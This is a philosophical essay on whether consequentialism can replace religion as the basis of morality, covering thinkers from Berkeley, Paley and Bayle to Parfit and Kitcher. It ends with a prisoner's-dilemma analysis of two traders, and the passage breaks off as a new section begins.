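# Consequentialism as a Secular Replacement for Religious Morality

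## What did religion supply to morality that a secular theory must replace?

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts, rules or institutions ultimately depends only on how good their consequences are. A consequentialist who condemns lying to patients, for example, objects only to what the lies do to the patients and to other people's trust in doctors. Elizabeth Anscombe, a critic of the view, coined the word in 1958, but its classic defenders were the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English philosophers Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The definition of consequentialism does not refer to God, which makes it a natural candidate to replace religion in supporting morality.

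Religion supplied morality with at least four things, which can be illustrated by someone who borrows money and promises to repay it. *Guidance* lets the borrower find out that repaying is right. *Authority* makes repaying a duty and not just a good idea. *Motivation* gets the borrower to repay even when he would rather keep the money. *Mutual trust* gives the lender enough reason to believe a stranger's promise to make the loan in the first place. Believers could get all four from one source, a God who knows what is good, commands it, rewards it, and watches people when nobody else does. A secular theory has to find a source for each, and one that provides guidance may still fail to provide trust.

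### Some definitions

Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being and counts everyone's equally. A utilitarian nurse with one dose of painkiller gives it to whoever will get the most relief from it, whether a brother or a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry points out that the view's common summary, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading, because a policy can make most people slightly happier and still be wrong by utilitarian standards if the few who lose by it lose more than the many gain. Other consequentialists count more than well-being. G. E. Moore, for example, added beauty and knowledge.

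Act consequentialists hold that an act is right if no available alternative has better consequences. So a borrower should repay a rich lender only if no other use of the money would do more good, and breaking the promise matters only for its effects, such as the lender's anger or loss of faith in borrowers. Rule consequentialists, whose best-known recent defender is Brad Hooker, hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. They would tell the same borrower to repay, because people would soon stop lending if the accepted rules let debtors decide for themselves whether to repay.

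A cooperative norm, such as repaying debts, is a shared rule that leaves a group better off when most members follow it, even though individuals can gain by breaking it. Moral practice is the everyday activity of teaching, following, enforcing and arguing about moral rules, as when a father makes his daughter take a stolen toy back to the shop and explains why.

The same encyclopedia entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, such as that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that similar benefits to different people matter equally. None of the claims involves God, so an atheist can hold them all. A clergyman can too, with some adjustment, and several of the early people who reasoned this way were clergymen.

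### Clergymen who reasoned from consequences

In 1712 the philosopher George Berkeley, in *Passive Obedience, or, the Christian Doctrine of Not Resisting the Supreme Power*, tried to prove to the students of Trinity College, Dublin, that subjects must never rebel. He argued from principles he thought were common to everyone, not from scripture. God is infinitely good and lacks nothing, he reasoned, so God must want human action to serve the good of his creatures. Before there are moral laws to keep or break, no person has a better claim on God's favour than any other, so God must want the good of all people, in every nation and age. Berkeley thus reached the utilitarian's impartial standard from theology. People could pursue this end either by each doing whatever seems best for the public on each occasion, or by all keeping fixed rules that would serve everyone's well-being if everyone kept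 them.

Berkeley rejected case-by-case judgement on two grounds. First, even good and clever people cannot foresee all the consequences of a single act, and calculating them would take too long to be useful. Second, nobody could judge anyone else's conduct. If each man's rule is his own opinion of the public good at that moment, that rule is "buried in his own breast, invisible to all but himself", so others cannot tell whether a perjurer believed he was serving the public good.

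Neither objection depends on God, so a secular writer can adopt both unchanged. Berkeley's next claim depends more on God. Defending the rule against resisting rulers, he argued that moral rules allow no exceptions, even where keeping one ruins your family and your country. He compared them to the laws of nature, which God leaves in force although they bring plagues and earthquakes. Someone who believes eternity matters far more than anything that happens on earth can accept this. Without that belief, it is hard to see how the consequences could justify a rule that ruins a whole country.

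Seventy-three years later another clergyman, William Paley, built a textbook on similar foundations. In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy*, he defined virtue by its subject, the good of mankind, its rule, God's will, and its motive, everlasting happiness. Students at English universities had to read Paley's moral philosophy until the 1850s, according to Can Wang, so for generations it was close to an official view.

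In Paley's theory, the good of mankind guides conduct. He thought people could learn God's will from scripture, where it is clear, and otherwise by asking whether an action tends to increase or reduce the general happiness. The second method works only if God wants people to be happy, which Paley inferred from the design of bodies. Teeth exist to chew, he argued, toothache is a by-product, and no anatomist has ever found an organ whose purpose is to hurt. Darwin's work has since removed most of this argument's force. Given the premise, however, Paley reasoned much as an atheist would. He considered a rich man who torments his whole neighbourhood and has a kind heir, so that killing him looks useful. Paley replied that the particular consequences may well be good, but the general consequence is the loss of the rule that only public authority may put people to death. Anyone who excuses this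 killer must also excuse everyone who thinks his neighbour better dead. Paley treated forgery the same way: the recipient of one forged coin loses a guinea, but a general permission to forge would put an end to money.

In religious morality, authority comes from the will of God. Paley asked why he must keep his word and listed six answers: it is right, it fits the nature of things, reason requires it, truth requires it, it serves the public good, and God wills it. He thought these all come to the same thing in practice, but that each of them, even the last, leaves the questioner free to ask why he should do that. To end the regress, he defined being obliged as having a violent motive that results from someone else's command. By this definition, a magistrate's order obliges people, but a reward for catching a thief does not, however tempting it is.

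For Paley, the violent motive is the expectation of heaven or hell. On his account, duty differs from prudence only in that dutiful people consider what they stand to gain or lose in the next world as well as in this one. At least one religious moralist, in a book hosted online by the Christian Classics Ethereal Library, found this repellent because it implies that the worst criminal is guilty only of a mistake about how to be happy.

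The complaint is fair, and Paley's account of authority is also incomplete. A robber who demands a purse at gunpoint issues a command and backs it with a violent motive, so he meets both of Paley's conditions, yet nobody thinks the victim has a duty to hand it over. God's authority must therefore depend on something besides his power, which Paley's definition leaves out. Berkeley cited the fact that God made us. Still, Paley saw what secular moralists would have to supply. Anyone who wants a morality "independent of a future state", he wrote, needs either a different idea of obligation or a proof that virtue makes people happier in this life than any other conduct would. Sidgwick later looked hard for such a proof and did not find it.

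Paley's argument from general consequences has trouble with secret crimes, because it rests on the example a crime sets and a perfectly hidden murder sets none. He gave two replies, of which a secular writer can keep only the first. The first was that excusing secret crimes would itself be a general rule, with terrible results, since people would constantly be disappearing. The second was that the Last Judgement will bring every secret to light.

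### An atheist's oath

People who must rely on another person's word have the most to fear from hidden wrongdoing, and religion gave them a form of security that Paley's definition omits. In *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke refused toleration to atheists because promises, covenants and oaths, "the bonds of human society", "can have no hold upon an atheist". He added that people who reject all religion can hardly claim toleration in its name. His reasoning about oaths is presumably that they call God to witness. When a believer swears, his listeners have some security because they know he expects punishment for a lie that no court could detect, whereas even an honest atheist cannot offer them that security.

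Many people agreed with Locke that society needed religion. *Bayle's Republic of Atheists* (2012) quotes a passage in which Sally Jenkinson lists Grotius, Hobbes and Spinoza beside Catholic statesmen such as Richelieu among those who thought shared religious belief held society together. The exception was Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who settled in Rotterdam after Louis XIV closed the academy where he was a professor. His *Various Thoughts on the Occasion of a Comet*, published in 1682, seven years before Locke's letter, is nominally about whether comets are divine warnings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* (2003) entry, most of it attacks the beliefs that nobody can live morally without believing in God and that no society can stay peaceful without religion.

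In the sections reprinted in Italian as *L'ateismo non produce mostri* (2010), Bayle argues that conduct is governed by temperament, habit, the pursuit of pleasure and the wish to please other people, rather than by creed. He grants that the case against atheists is convincing in the abstract, since someone who expects infinite reward for virtue and endless pain for vice will choose virtue, while someone who expects neither will please himself and swear falsely over trifles. But he thinks experience contradicts it. Visitors from another world who had only heard Christian doctrine described would predict that Christians compete with each other in mercy and forgiveness, and a fortnight among Christians would show them they were wrong. He adds that ambition, greed, envy and lust appear in every nation, whatever its creed. Since atheists have the same temperaments, habits and desires as other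 people, they could live together decently if their society punished crimes and attached honour and disgrace to certain acts. Their society would have honest traders and people who help the poor, some for praise and some to have friends when they need them. It would also have criminals, but no more than pagan societies have.

Bayle had little evidence for this. He could name individual atheists with a reputation for virtue, from Epicurus to Lucilio Vanini, but no atheist society. According to the libertarian writer George H. Smith, Bayle also claimed that none of the many criminals who were executed turned out to be atheists. That proves little in a century when the authorities burned Vanini for denying God, since a condemned man had good reason to hide his atheism.

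Bayle also hedged in his later *Dictionnaire historique et critique*, insisting that he had credited atheists with decent morals but never with true virtue, because self-love lay behind everything they did. By then he had reason to be cautious. Levitin (2022) finds that the comet book caused no controversy until the theologian Pierre Jurieu turned on Bayle in the early 1690s. Caution less easily explains another passage, which Smith finds very difficult to reconcile with the rest. In it Bayle gives nearly the same argument as Locke, that magistrates may punish atheists who spread their views because fear of divine justice helps to uphold the laws.

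Bayle's substitutes for religion were the courts and reputation, which influence conduct that other people can see. An oath matters most for conduct they can't see, and for that conduct he could offer only temperament and upbringing, which may be enough. Paley himself conceded that people act far more from habit than from reflection, and that a man who stops to reason about his duty while tempted will almost certainly reach the wrong conclusion. If so, the fear of hell probably doesn't keep most believers honest at the moment of choice, though Paley would answer that it formed the habit.

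### Taking God out

Bentham kept the test of general happiness and dropped the theology. He thought pain and pleasure both determine what people do and show what they ought to do, so he did not need a divine commander. He still faced the objection that society needs religion even if religion is false. *Bentham, Mill, Grote, and An Analysis of the Influence of Natural Religion* (Fuller, 2008) recounts how George Grote, later a historian of Greece, turned Bentham's manuscripts on this objection into a book. The book appeared in 1822 as *Analysis of the influence of natural religion*, under the pseudonym Philip Beauchamp, and examines whether religion makes people happier on earth. According to an opening note, available in NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, hardly anyone had considered that question separately, and critics who disputed the truth of religion had accepted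 being called enemies of mankind almost without protest.

Mill read the book that same year, as a teenager, and later named it among the works that formed him. In remarks used as the foreword to the NZETC text, he calls the usefulness of religion the most important part of the whole debate, in an age when real belief was weak but people still thought it necessary for morals. He cites "Beauchamp" and returns to the question in *The Utility of Religion*, an essay written in the 1850s and published after his death, where he proposes a "religion of humanity" without an afterlife. Liberty Fund has published the central passage as *John Stuart Mill on the "religion of humanity" (c. 1858)*. In it, Mill argues that education has taught people to feel, and not merely to believe, that their country's good comes before everything else, so it could also teach them to feel "the same absolute obligation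 towards the universal good".

This is promising as an answer about motivation, though patriots usually have a rival country to feel patriotic against, and humanity has none. It is weaker as an answer about authority, because training can make people feel bound to almost anything, including things they have no duty to do. Mill also defended the good effects of hoping for an afterlife in "Theism", which he wrote about ten years later. *The Utility of Religious Illusion* (2000) argues that he had no grounds for dismissing the hope of ultimate justice as useless, since it need not corrupt anyone's mind or morals. This is awkward for anyone who wants to replace religion on consequentialist grounds, because if a false hope does more good than harm, a consequentialist has a reason to leave it alone, or even to spread it.

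### Parfit's hopes and Rosen's doubts

More than a century after Mill's essay, Derek Parfit (1984) wrote that non-religious ethics was still at a very early stage. In *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the closing section of *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that belief in gods had held moral reasoning back and that a majority had only recently come to disbelieve openly. He thought people might one day agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, and since nobody could know whether they would, "it is not irrational to have high hopes".

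Michael Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics*, a review of Parfit's later work, doubts both Parfit's claim that religion held back moral reasoning and his forecast for secular ethics. Mainstream Western Christians have held that God's commands coincide with what people can recognise as good by their own reason, which is why Catholic moralists felt free to borrow so much from Aristotle. On this view, religion never obstructed moral reasoning. Berkeley and Paley support Rosen's position, since both argued about consequences at length and in public. The *Analysis* supports Parfit's, since a work asking whether religion does any good had to appear under a pseudonym.

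As for the forecast, Rosen sees no sign that moral agreement has grown as religious belief has declined. Everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, but ancient opinion was about as unanimous in accepting it, so this huge moral improvement didn't increase agreement. Secular people still disagree among themselves about life and death, and about equality. The comparison with science doesn't help much either, because climate scientists can test their theories whatever the public thinks, while Parfit's method rests on intuition. Rosen cannot see how anyone could tell clear intuitions from clouded ones. Even full agreement would settle only what is right and perhaps why it binds. A borrower would still need a motive to repay a loan, and the lender would still need a reason to expect repayment.

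In *On What Matters*, Parfit wrote that if people cannot resolve their moral disagreements, they have reason to doubt that there are any true moral principles. He tried to show that followers of Kant, contractualists (who ground morality in what everyone could agree to) and consequentialists all arrive at a form of rule consequentialism, on which everyone should follow the principles that would make things go best as universal laws. Rosen, reviewing the book, objects to Parfit's reading of Kant. Parfit takes Kant to require that people could consent to how others treat them, relying on a sentence that contains the German verb *einstimmen*. Rosen takes the verb to mean agreeing in the way two watches agree, which has nothing to do with consent. If Rosen is right, Parfit's route from Kant to rule consequentialism starts from a view Kant did not hold.

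## What is morality for if no god ordained it?

Parfit hoped that people would one day agree on moral truths. Other secular philosophers start with what moral rules do for the people who live under them. They think people made morality to deal with a problem, and that anyone can judge it by how well it does so. On this view, keeping promises has a point whether or not God exists. But the point may not be the same for everyone, and most of the view's difficulties come from that possibility.

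### Hume, Warnock and Mackie

David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) why people leave each other's property alone. He noticed that a thief can take possessions undamaged, unlike health or a cheerful temper, and that there are never enough possessions to go round. Most people also care far more about themselves, their relatives and their friends than about strangers. Together these facts make everyone's belongings insecure. Hume thought the remedy was a convention in which each person leaves the others' things alone on the understanding that they will do the same. This requires no promises, just as two men in a boat can row in time without a contract because each sees that the boat goes nowhere otherwise.

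People first adopt the convention out of self-interest, and moral feeling comes afterwards. Once the rule exists, people sympathise with anyone who suffers when it is broken, even strangers, so they come to think of theft as wrong and not merely inconvenient. Hume added that the rules would be useless if nature gave everyone plenty, or if people loved strangers as they love themselves.

In the 1970s two Oxford philosophers applied this kind of account to morality as a whole. G. J. Warnock argued in *The Object of Morality* (1971) that human life tends to go badly by default because resources, knowledge, intelligence and, above all, sympathy are limited. He held that the object of morality is to counteract limited sympathy, and concluded that people need to be disposed to avoid harming others, to be fair, to help and not to deceive. J. L. Mackie accepted this diagnosis in *Ethics: Inventing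 Right and Wrong* (1977). As an error theorist, he held that moral claims purport to state objective facts and are all false. He therefore thought that people had to make a morality, and had good reason to, rather than discover a true one.

### Kitcher's story

The fullest account of how they might have made it comes from Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science whose book *The Ethical Project* appeared in 2011. His *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) begins with chimpanzees and bonobos, which live in groups of mixed age and sex, as early hominids probably did. He argues that animals can live that way only if they are capable of psychological altruism, which means adjusting their own wishes to fit what they think another animal wants, without expecting anything back. The tendency began with care for offspring, and he thinks it spread to unrelated animals because weak ones that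 formed alliances survived better than those that did not.

This altruism is fragile. A chimpanzee may share with an ally and ignore everyone else, or ignore even the ally when there is good food. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when one animal or person fails to respond to another's wishes or needs. These failures cause quarrels, and the animals make up by grooming each other. *Genealogies of Ethics* (Adams, 2012) quotes Kitcher's estimate that this grooming takes three to six hours a day at tense times. A band that spends so long making peace cannot grow very large or do much else.

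Human ancestors got out of this predicament by learning to follow rules. Kitcher says the simplest form of this is the ability to tell oneself "Don't do that!" before doing something that usually leads to trouble. The first motive was fear of the consequences. The first rules were probably to share food and not to start fights, and he pictures the members of a band agreeing on them in conversation. Every adult had a say, because a small band with rivals nearby needed them all.

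Different groups then tried out different codes. Kitcher borrows Mill's phrase "experiments of living" for this, and supposes that codes spread when the groups using them did well. A rule about sharing might lead a band to store food, then to divide up the work, then to trade with a neighboring band. Trade is possible only if visitors are safe, so some protection would reach outsiders. For much of prehistory, Kitcher offers what he calls a "how possibly" explanation, meant to show that people could have got from ape society to written law codes without a revelation. He does not claim to know that things happened in this order.

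Kitcher thinks that successful groups got more compliance by using the fear of all-seeing ancestors, spirits and gods, which can affect even a person who is alone. He treats this fear as one strand of conscience, along with awe, pride and fellow feeling. He can therefore grant Locke that religion helped to hold people to their word, and still maintain that a conscience can do without it. The religious philosopher John Hare is sceptical. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 8.4.2, "Philip Kitcher"*, a summary of Hare's critique, reports that of 23 hunter-gatherer societies in a comparative sample, only one had a high god who cared about morals. Religion therefore probably did not start with fear of a divine judge, though belief in lesser spirits may have helped to enforce some rules.

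Kitcher compares moral progress with progress in transport. Engineers can make travel faster and safer without any idea of a perfect vehicle, and people can likewise improve a moral code by making it better at remedying altruism failures. Morality also acquires new functions, such as widening the range of lives people can lead, and these sometimes conflict with the original one. His main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman did it, felt uneasy, and spent most of his adult life campaigning against slavery. Kitcher finds no moment in Woolman's journal when Woolman detected a moral fact that his neighbours had missed. Woolman started a conversation that eventually led people to see that ignoring a slave's wishes was an altruism failure like any other.

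On this account, moral truths are the rules that would survive however long moral progress continued. In Kitcher's view, which he calls "dynamic consequentialism", moral principles rest on the attempt to make the world better, and people may keep revising what they count as better. He currently proposes that everyone should have a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life.

### Sixty societies

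If morality exists to help people cooperate, people everywhere should approve of cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They predicted that no society would think any of these bad.

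They took a random sample of 60 societies, balanced by region, from a large archive of ethnographies and extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, from sources published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had marked as relevant. After the three discussed their disagreements, they had 962 observations, and in 961 of them people approved of the behaviour. The exception came from the Chuuk. One ethnographer found that they admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

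A result of 961 to one is impressive, but the method helped produce it. Coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Before discussion, agreement between coders was only moderate overall (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and for dividing disputed goods it was 0.14, barely better than chance. Ethnographers had recorded evidence on an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. Curry and colleagues also allow that people may condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. This exception is sensible, but it would also let them explain away many counterexamples.

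The study's bigger limit is its definition of cooperation. Helping one's group included siding with it in disputes, favouring its members and going to war to defend it. Respecting property meant not stealing "from your group at least". A raiding party that fought bravely, obeyed its chief and shared the loot fairly would score well on most of the list, despite the harm to its victims. So the study is good evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of cooperating with their own side, but it has no category for treating outsiders and insiders equally well, as utilitarians ask.

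### Does it matter how morality began?

Among the many critics of Kitcher's history, Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) argue in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?* that it starts far too late. Kitcher dates the ethical project to at least 50,000 years ago, when people had full language. Braddock and Rosenberg argue that people could not have developed language without already having some rule against lying, which is always tempting. Early humans also had many children, close together, who stayed helpless for years. Mothers could cope only if others shared the childcare, and nobody could spend time improving hand axes or teaching other people's children to make them without some way of being repaid in food. All of this, they argue, needed rules long before Kitcher's date.

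In *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, Kitcher (2012) says that 50,000 years was a minimum and that he would accept an earlier date. He adds that altruism failures were part of every problem on his critics' list, since people who ignore each other's needs will not manage to share childcare either. That may be so, but it makes the concept very broad. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues object in *Deus Ex Machina* that he applies it to nearly every kind of social interaction, and at one point to someone who fails to develop their own talents. They also doubt the campfire conversations. Evolutionary game theorists have shown that people can settle into rules through repeated dealings, without discussing them, which is roughly what Hume said about the rowers.

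There are other candidates for the original function of morality. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that rules may have begun as a way to eat together without disgusting one another, or to keep the group away from poisons and parasites. If a history only has to be possible, the number of candidates is unlimited. In *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue* (Mantzavinos 2012), for example, a student proposes that egalitarian bands did best because invisible angels helped them.

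Even if Kitcher has the history exactly right, it doesn't follow that people should carry on with the morality they inherited. Trial by ordeal once settled disputes, and nobody takes that as a reason to bring it back. O'Connor and colleagues press this point, arguing that people can't help starting from inherited morality, but that this practical necessity doesn't make continuity valuable in itself. Kitcher answers that he never meant to derive values from facts alone. He says people already have moral commitments, and learning where these came from can reasonably lead them to revise some, as when someone learns that a cherished institution is a distortion of an older one.

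Adams offers a simpler defence. People still fail to respond to each other's needs, moral rules still help, and nobody has come up with anything better. This seems right, but it no longer relies on the history of morality. Promise-keeping is justified by the good it does today, and it would do the same good if people had invented it last week. The functional argument is therefore strongest as an ordinary consequentialist one.

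It also makes moral rules depend on circumstances, a feature of consequentialism that some people dislike. Braddock and Rosenberg point out that rules which help when goods are moderately scarce may do harm when they are desperately scarce. If two people have only enough food for one, sharing it equally kills both. Kitcher accepts that moral truths depend on lasting facts about human life, such as people's living together and needing information from one another, and says that fully self-sufficient angels would have no ethics.

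### Landlords and soldiers

Saying that morality solves a problem leaves open whose problem it is. Imagine a country where a few landlords take most of the grain. The peasants riot, barns burn, and everyone is worse off. The landlords could stop the riots by sharing the grain, or by hiring good enough soldiers.

Buchanan (2012) argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* that Kitcher alternates between two descriptions of what morality is for. In the first, its function is to avoid the social costs of altruism failures, such as riots. In the second, it is to remedy the failures themselves, which means giving some weight to everyone's wishes. Kitcher needs the first description at the start because he wants to explain morality by something that is not yet moral, and people can want fewer riots without already having a morality. He needs the second when he condemns repressive elites,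 who he says treat only the symptoms. In a small band where everyone could threaten to stop cooperating, both functions required the same thing, since the only way to have peace was to satisfy everyone. Once some people can safely ignore others, they can keep the peace without giving weight to everyone's wishes. Buchanan doubts that even the early bands were so equal, given the evidence of inequality between men and women in many such societies. Kitcher finds that evidence controversial and relies on studies of the !Kung, hunter-gatherers who make an effort to keep anyone from rising above the rest.

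Kitcher answers the main charge with a medical comparison. He argues that altruism failures are so common, and spoil so many different plans, that people have to treat the underlying cause, as they would with a parasite. He says that under Stone Age conditions people could not in fact solve the problem without attending to everybody. He never assumed that everyone's wishes deserve equal weight. This may clear him of building morality into the start of his account, but it does little to answer the objection about the landlords, who live in different conditions. He concedes another of Buchanan's complaints, that the book neglects the way people reason with each other about their rules.

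Michael Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, considers what follows if function settles which moral claims are true. People ignore enormous amounts of pain, in animals and in other people, without any loss of cooperation, so it would be good to relieve pain only where ignoring it would disrupt cooperation. Women would be men's equals only to the extent that men need women's cooperation. Smith adds that a belief in equality might keep the peace so well partly because men don't live up to it. If women came to believe that men fully accepted their equality, they might press less hard for actual changes, and men could then give up less.

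Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, Amia Srinivasan asks what Kitcher could say to someone who proposed to ease social tension through fascism or genocide. Kitcher answers that such proposals do not fit with any workable method for deciding moral questions, whereas his own ideal fits a conversation that includes all human beings, even those not yet born. Srinivasan replies that doing whatever the Leader says is a coherent method. Explaining why that method is horrible requires appealing to the people it crushes, and they have a place in the conversation because Kitcher chose to include them, whereas the landlords would have included fewer people.

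### Strangers

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak ever to resist them or make them regret mistreating it. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but would not owe them justice, and that the creatures could have no property. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves in this position towards the "Indians", and had thrown off all restraints of justice in dealing with them.

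The sociologist Christian Smith uses the same gap to argue against secular moralists. In *Atheist Overreach* (2018), he grants that atheists can be good people and asks how good they have reason to be. In his view, an atheist has a fair case for being honest and kind to neighbours, colleagues and fellow citizens, since their cooperation makes life better and their anger makes it worse. But many secular writers also want universal benevolence and human rights, including for poor people on other continents who will never be able to repay a kindness or avenge an injury. Smith thinks the benefits of cooperation give no reason to go that far.

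This objection to the functional account is hard to answer. Kitcher extends morality to outsiders through trade, which covers people who have something to sell. He also argues that altruism failures have become a global problem because people now affect each other across the whole world. Buchanan doubts that the rich have much to fear from this problem, since they have been very good at shielding themselves from the harms of inequality. He points out that the idea of human rights developed in opposition to the view that a person's standing depends on what he can contribute or threaten. The idea gained ground after the Second World War, in reaction to a regime that had described some people as "useless eaters".

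Christian Smith's argument has less force against consequentialism itself. He asks what reasons atheists have to be moral, then looks mostly at what they and their group stand to gain. To a utilitarian, a famine victim's hunger is also a reason to send food, whoever the victim is and whether or not he can do anything in return. Smith can still fairly ask where that reason comes from, and one answer is that secular people got it from Christianity.

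### Borrowed from Christianity?

Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) that people who give up the Christian God have no right to Christian morality, because he regarded Christianity as a system that must be accepted or rejected whole. He made the argument in a short attack on the novelist George Eliot, who had lost her Christian faith but kept most of its morals. He thought the English believed they knew good and evil by intuition because Christian values had ruled them for so long that they had forgotten the source.

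In *Dominion* (2019), the historian Tom Holland argues that human rights and secular humanism still depend on Christianity. He had loved Greece and Rome since boyhood but gradually came to find their values alien. Caesar could boast of slaughter and enslavement in Gaul, and few Romans thought that suffering gave the weak any claim on the strong. Holland traces the later concern for the weak to the worship of a god who had died on a cross, a slave's punishment.

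Historically, there is a good deal of truth in this. Woolman argued from scripture, and Berkeley derived the impartial standard from God's goodness. But Woolman's opponents read the same Bible, and Kitcher notes that the Puritan minister Cotton Mather thought it a duty to acquire slaves. Christians were also not the first to care about everybody. In the fifth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mozi called for impartial concern for all because, he argued, partiality leads to war, theft and misery. He reasoned from consequences, though he also said that Heaven wanted people to be impartial.

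Even if every secular humanist did get the idea from Christians, that wouldn't settle whether they are entitled to it. In the London Review of Books, Srinivasan gives the example of Sarah, who thinks it good to keep promises. Explaining how she came to think so, perhaps through evolution, is different from giving reasons that support it, such as what she owes to someone who relied on her word. Similarly, Kepler had religious reasons for expecting the heavens to follow mathematical laws, but atheists can use his laws of planetary motion without sharing his Lutheran faith.

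Nietzsche could reply that astronomers can check Kepler's laws against the planets, whereas universal concern may have had no support except the belief that God loves everyone. If so, people who stop believing in God lose their reason for universal concern and hold on to it out of habit. To answer this objection, a secular moralist has to offer another reason for it.

### Reasons to count everyone

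In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the utilitarian Peter Singer argues that reasoning can extend moral concern beyond one's own group. He accepts that altruism evolved among relatives and partners in exchange. Once people began to talk, they had to defend their conduct to each other. "Because it suits me" persuades nobody else, so anyone who wants the group's approval has to give reasons that its other members can accept, and gets used to treating his own interests as one set among many. Sooner or later someone will ask why the group's interests should matter more than those of outsiders, if no member's interests matter more just because they are his own. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go when they stepped on.

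Singer's argument supplies the moral reasoning that Buchanan found missing in Kitcher, and it probably describes part of how slavery ended. Still, people can stop short of impartial concern for everyone. Slave-owners mostly had to justify themselves to other free men, and could do so for centuries. Members of any group can also consistently accept and apply the principle "Everyone should look after their own". Singer can reply that, once people think about it, the line between groups looks as arbitrary as the line between oneself and one's neighbour. Many people do find it arbitrary, but the argument won't compel those who don't.

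The economist John Harsanyi had made a more exact argument in the 1950s. He imagined a person choosing between two societies without knowing who they would be in either, but with an equal chance of being each of its *n* members. According to the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person picks the option with the higher expected well-being, which here is the members' average well-being, (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*, where each *U* is one member's well-being. When both societies have the same number of people, the one with the higher average also has the higher total, so an impartial and rational chooser ranks them as a utilitarian would.

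The result depends on who is in the lottery. Suppose that in one society 60 citizens have a well-being of 9 each and 40 slaves have 1, while in another all 100 people have 7. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 expects 5.8 in the first society and 7 in the second, so he chooses to abolish slavery. A person certain to be a citizen would get 9 in the first and 7 in the second, and reasons just as correctly when he chooses to keep the slaves. Harsanyi knew that the result depended on the equal chance, and he used it to distinguish a person's moral preferences from his personal ones. If one person's well-being can be compared with another's, which some economists deny, his argument shows people who already want to be impartial how to choose, but it gives the citizen no reason to enter the lottery.

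Mackie agreed with Warnock about what morality is for, but he called the demand that everyone care equally about everyone "the ethics of fantasy", because people will never do it. Warnock thought that morality should protect anyone who can suffer. They could disagree about this because their shared account of morality's function covers only what moral rules do for the people who keep them and leaves open how much anyone else matters. A utilitarian has to add that a benefit or a harm counts the same whoever receives it.

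Believers need an equivalent. Berkeley relied on a God without favourites, but plenty of people have worshipped gods who had them.

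## How can good consequences justify rules of cooperation?

People who count everyone's well-being equally want their group to be better off, and cooperative norms such as keeping promises help achieve that. In many cases, these people would therefore cooperate without any rule. In others, they could do more good by cheating, and a consequentialist who wants to support the norm there too needs a further argument.

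### Two traders

Imagine two traders in distant towns who have promised to send each other goods. Each can send his goods or keep them, and must choose before he learns what the other has done. The table gives the results in units of well-being.

| What they do | First trader gets | Second trader gets | Total | Total if a lone cheat gets 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both send | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second sends | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
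| Only the first sends | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Neither sends | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In Parfit's version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), each suspect gets two years if both stay silent and ten if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither confesses than if both do.

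An egoistic trader keeps his goods because he gains more by keeping them whatever the other trader does. If the other sends, he gets 5 by keeping and 3 by sending. If the other keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and nothing by sending. Two egoists therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. A trader who wants the highest total sends his goods, because sending raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other sends and from 2 to 5 if the other keeps. Two such traders reach the total of 6 without any rule, punishment or watching God.

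Now suppose that a lone cheat gets 8, perhaps because he badly needs what is in the parcels. Someone who expects the other trader to send can now raise the total from 6 to 8 by cheating, so an act consequentialist cheats. If both traders reason this way, neither sends anything and the total is 2, the worst result in the table. They would have done far better with a rule that promises are to be kept. (If cheating always paid 8, they would do better still by taking turns at it, which would give each an average of 4. The case for a firm rule is strongest when the 8 comes up only occasionally and each trader judges for himself when it has.)

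Parfit thought true two-person dilemmas are rare, because people who will meet again can reward or punish each other. Dilemmas involving many people are common. A fisherman on an overfished lake catches more if he does not hold back, but if nobody holds back, everyone soon catches less. A utilitarian fisherman would restrict his catch, because otherwise the others together would lose more than he would gain. But he has to count losses that are tiny for each of them, which Parfit thought most people wrongly ignore. Fishermen who ignored them could ruin the lake without ever doing anything they believed to be wrong.

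### Other people's children

Most people think they have special duties to their own children, friends, patients and fellow citizens. Parfit argues that these duties can trap people in the same way selfishness can.

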